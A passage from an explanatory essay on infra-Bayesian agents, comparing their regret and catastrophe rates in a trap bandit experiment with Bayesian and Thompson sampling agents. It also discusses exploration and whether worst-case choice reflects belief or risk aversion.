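Like the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent gives equal prior weight to the two arrangements of the arms. But it combines the safe and risky worlds in a union, without weights, while each Bayesian agent assigns a probability to the world being risky. Regret here is expected regret, so it depends on how often an agent pulls the wrong arm, not on whether the large loss occurs.

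| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 624 | 64.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 99% | 38.4 | 8.0% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 580.8 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
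| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

We can infer the agents' choices from their regret. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to regret. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's 95th percentile is 40.0, equal to 100 such pulls, so the runs appear to last 100 rounds. Its median is 39.6, or 99 × 0.4, so in a typical run the agent pulled the better arm once and the worse arm 99 times.

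The 9.6 also corresponds to one pull of the better-paying arm in a risky world. If the large loss has a probability of 1 per cent, that arm's mean reward is 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 below the other arm's 0.3. So in both safe and risky worlds, the agent finds out which arm pays more often and then avoids it. It learns the arrangement of the arms because it has a prior over arrangements, but it stays pessimistic about the trap because it has no prior over safe and risky worlds.

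The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior seems to learn about the trap only by triggering it. Until the first catastrophe, a risky world looks almost exactly like a safe one, and each uneventful pull makes the agent slightly more confident that the world is safe. An agent that pulls the arm until a catastrophe occurs has a 63 per cent chance of one within 100 rounds, close to the 64.5 per cent in the experiment. Its median regret of 624 corresponds to 65 pulls.

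This is better evidence for worst-case robustness than the experiment with ambiguous ranges. Once an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, avoiding that arm risks a regret of at most 40 over 100 rounds, while pulling it until a catastrophe occurs risks about 600 in expectation. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret would therefore be cautious here too.

But a Bayesian doesn't need an accurate prior to be equally cautious. If the probability of a risky world is $w$, the better-paying arm has an expected reward of $0.7 - 10w$, which is below 0.3 whenever $w$ is above 4 per cent. The true share of risky worlds was 99 per cent, but a Bayesian who put it at only 10 per cent would still have avoided the trap. The wrong prior in the experiment was 1 per cent, which is below the threshold.

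In the mostly safe worlds, leaving the ambiguity in place raised the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret to about 39 above the greedy Bayesian's. The infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian had one in 1.5 per cent of runs. At a loss of 1,000 each, those catastrophes average 15 per run, so the protection added more regret than it prevented. It could still be worth having if the designer doesn't trust the estimate that only 1 per cent of worlds are risky, or thinks that −1,000 understates the harm.

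More data would not easily have shown whether the world was risky. Even in a risky world, 100 pulls of the trapped arm cause no catastrophe 37 per cent of the time. In the ten-round problem, by contrast, one pull of B shows which kind it is and loses at most 0.4.

### Learning without exploration

None of these experiments shows the agent exploring. In the trap bandit, one arm always has a reward rate of 0.7 and the other 0.3, so pulling either arm gives evidence about both. The agent can learn which arm is which while pulling the one it prefers.

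The agent also chooses greedily in that experiment, by the lower expectation of its immediate reward. This matters because a prior over credal sets produces exploration only if the agent ranks plans that extend over many rounds. In the ten-round problem with equal weights on the two kinds of B, a greedy agent values the first pull of B at

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.4,$$

which is less than A's 0.5. It would always pull A, even though trying B once is worth more over the ten rounds (5.8 compared with 5.0). A greedy agent tries B only if the weight on the good kind is above two-thirds, whereas an agent that plans over all ten rounds needs a weight of only one-sixth.

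Aryal and colleagues say the extensions they are pursuing include multi-step decisions. They leave open how to scale the method to continuous states, large classes of hypotheses and neural networks. Their code is public, but no one seems to have independently replicated their results so far.

### Belief or aversion to risk

In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's results match those of a Bayesian who is 99 per cent sure there is a trap. Someone watching the agent couldn't tell whether it expects the trap or only wants to avoid it, whatever that takes. This illustrates the general objection that worst-case choice mixes beliefs about the world with an attitude to risk. A credal set is meant to represent what the evidence leaves open, but the evidence doesn't require an agent to act on the worst distribution in the set.

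Infra-Bayesian pessimism can lead to different choices than risk aversion. Suppose another agent is producing a sequence of bits, and a gambler suspects that 1 is slightly more common than 0. A risk-averse gambler might make a small bet on 1. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats the bits as wholly ambiguous would not bet at all. If its reward is proportional to money, an agent whose credal set made the bet favourable would stake as much as it could. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that a learner that also had a hypothesis under which the bits are partly predictable could bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

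Offsets make the objection harder to answer. In the ten-round problem, suppose the agent has one evaluator for an environment where B always pays 0.9 and another for an environment where B always pays 0.1. With no offsets, the agent always pulls A. Suppose instead that the second evaluator has an offset of 4, the difference between the best achievable totals in the two environments, 9 and 5.

| Policy | B pays 0.9, offset 0 | B pays 0.1, offset 4 | Lower expectation |
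|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Always B | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Try B once | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The agent now tries B. Its largest regrets under the three policies are 4.0, 4.0 and 0.4, and each lower expectation is 9 minus the corresponding regret. The offset has turned a maximin agent into one that minimises its maximum regret, although both evaluators still describe the same two environments. The offset changes how heavily the agent weighs a missed opportunity, so the list of evaluators represents more than the agent's beliefs.

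The main argument for choosing by the worst case is that it guarantees a patient agent a minimum reward whenever a hypothesis in a learnable class is true. Choosing by the best case within each hypothesis gives no comparable guarantee, because an environment can satisfy the hypothesis and still yield far less reward than the best case. On this view, a credal set specifies when a guarantee applies, and an offset adjusts how much reward the agent must get in each environment.

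This explains why a designer might want the minimum, but it also implies that the evaluators reflect the designer's preferences as well as the evidence. In the trap bandit, a designer could keep preferences separate from evidence by giving the Bayesian agent a 10 per cent prior on a risky world. The agent would be just as cautious at first, but about 100 pulls of the higher-reward arm without a catastrophe, perhaps from someone else's records, would be enough to overcome that caution.
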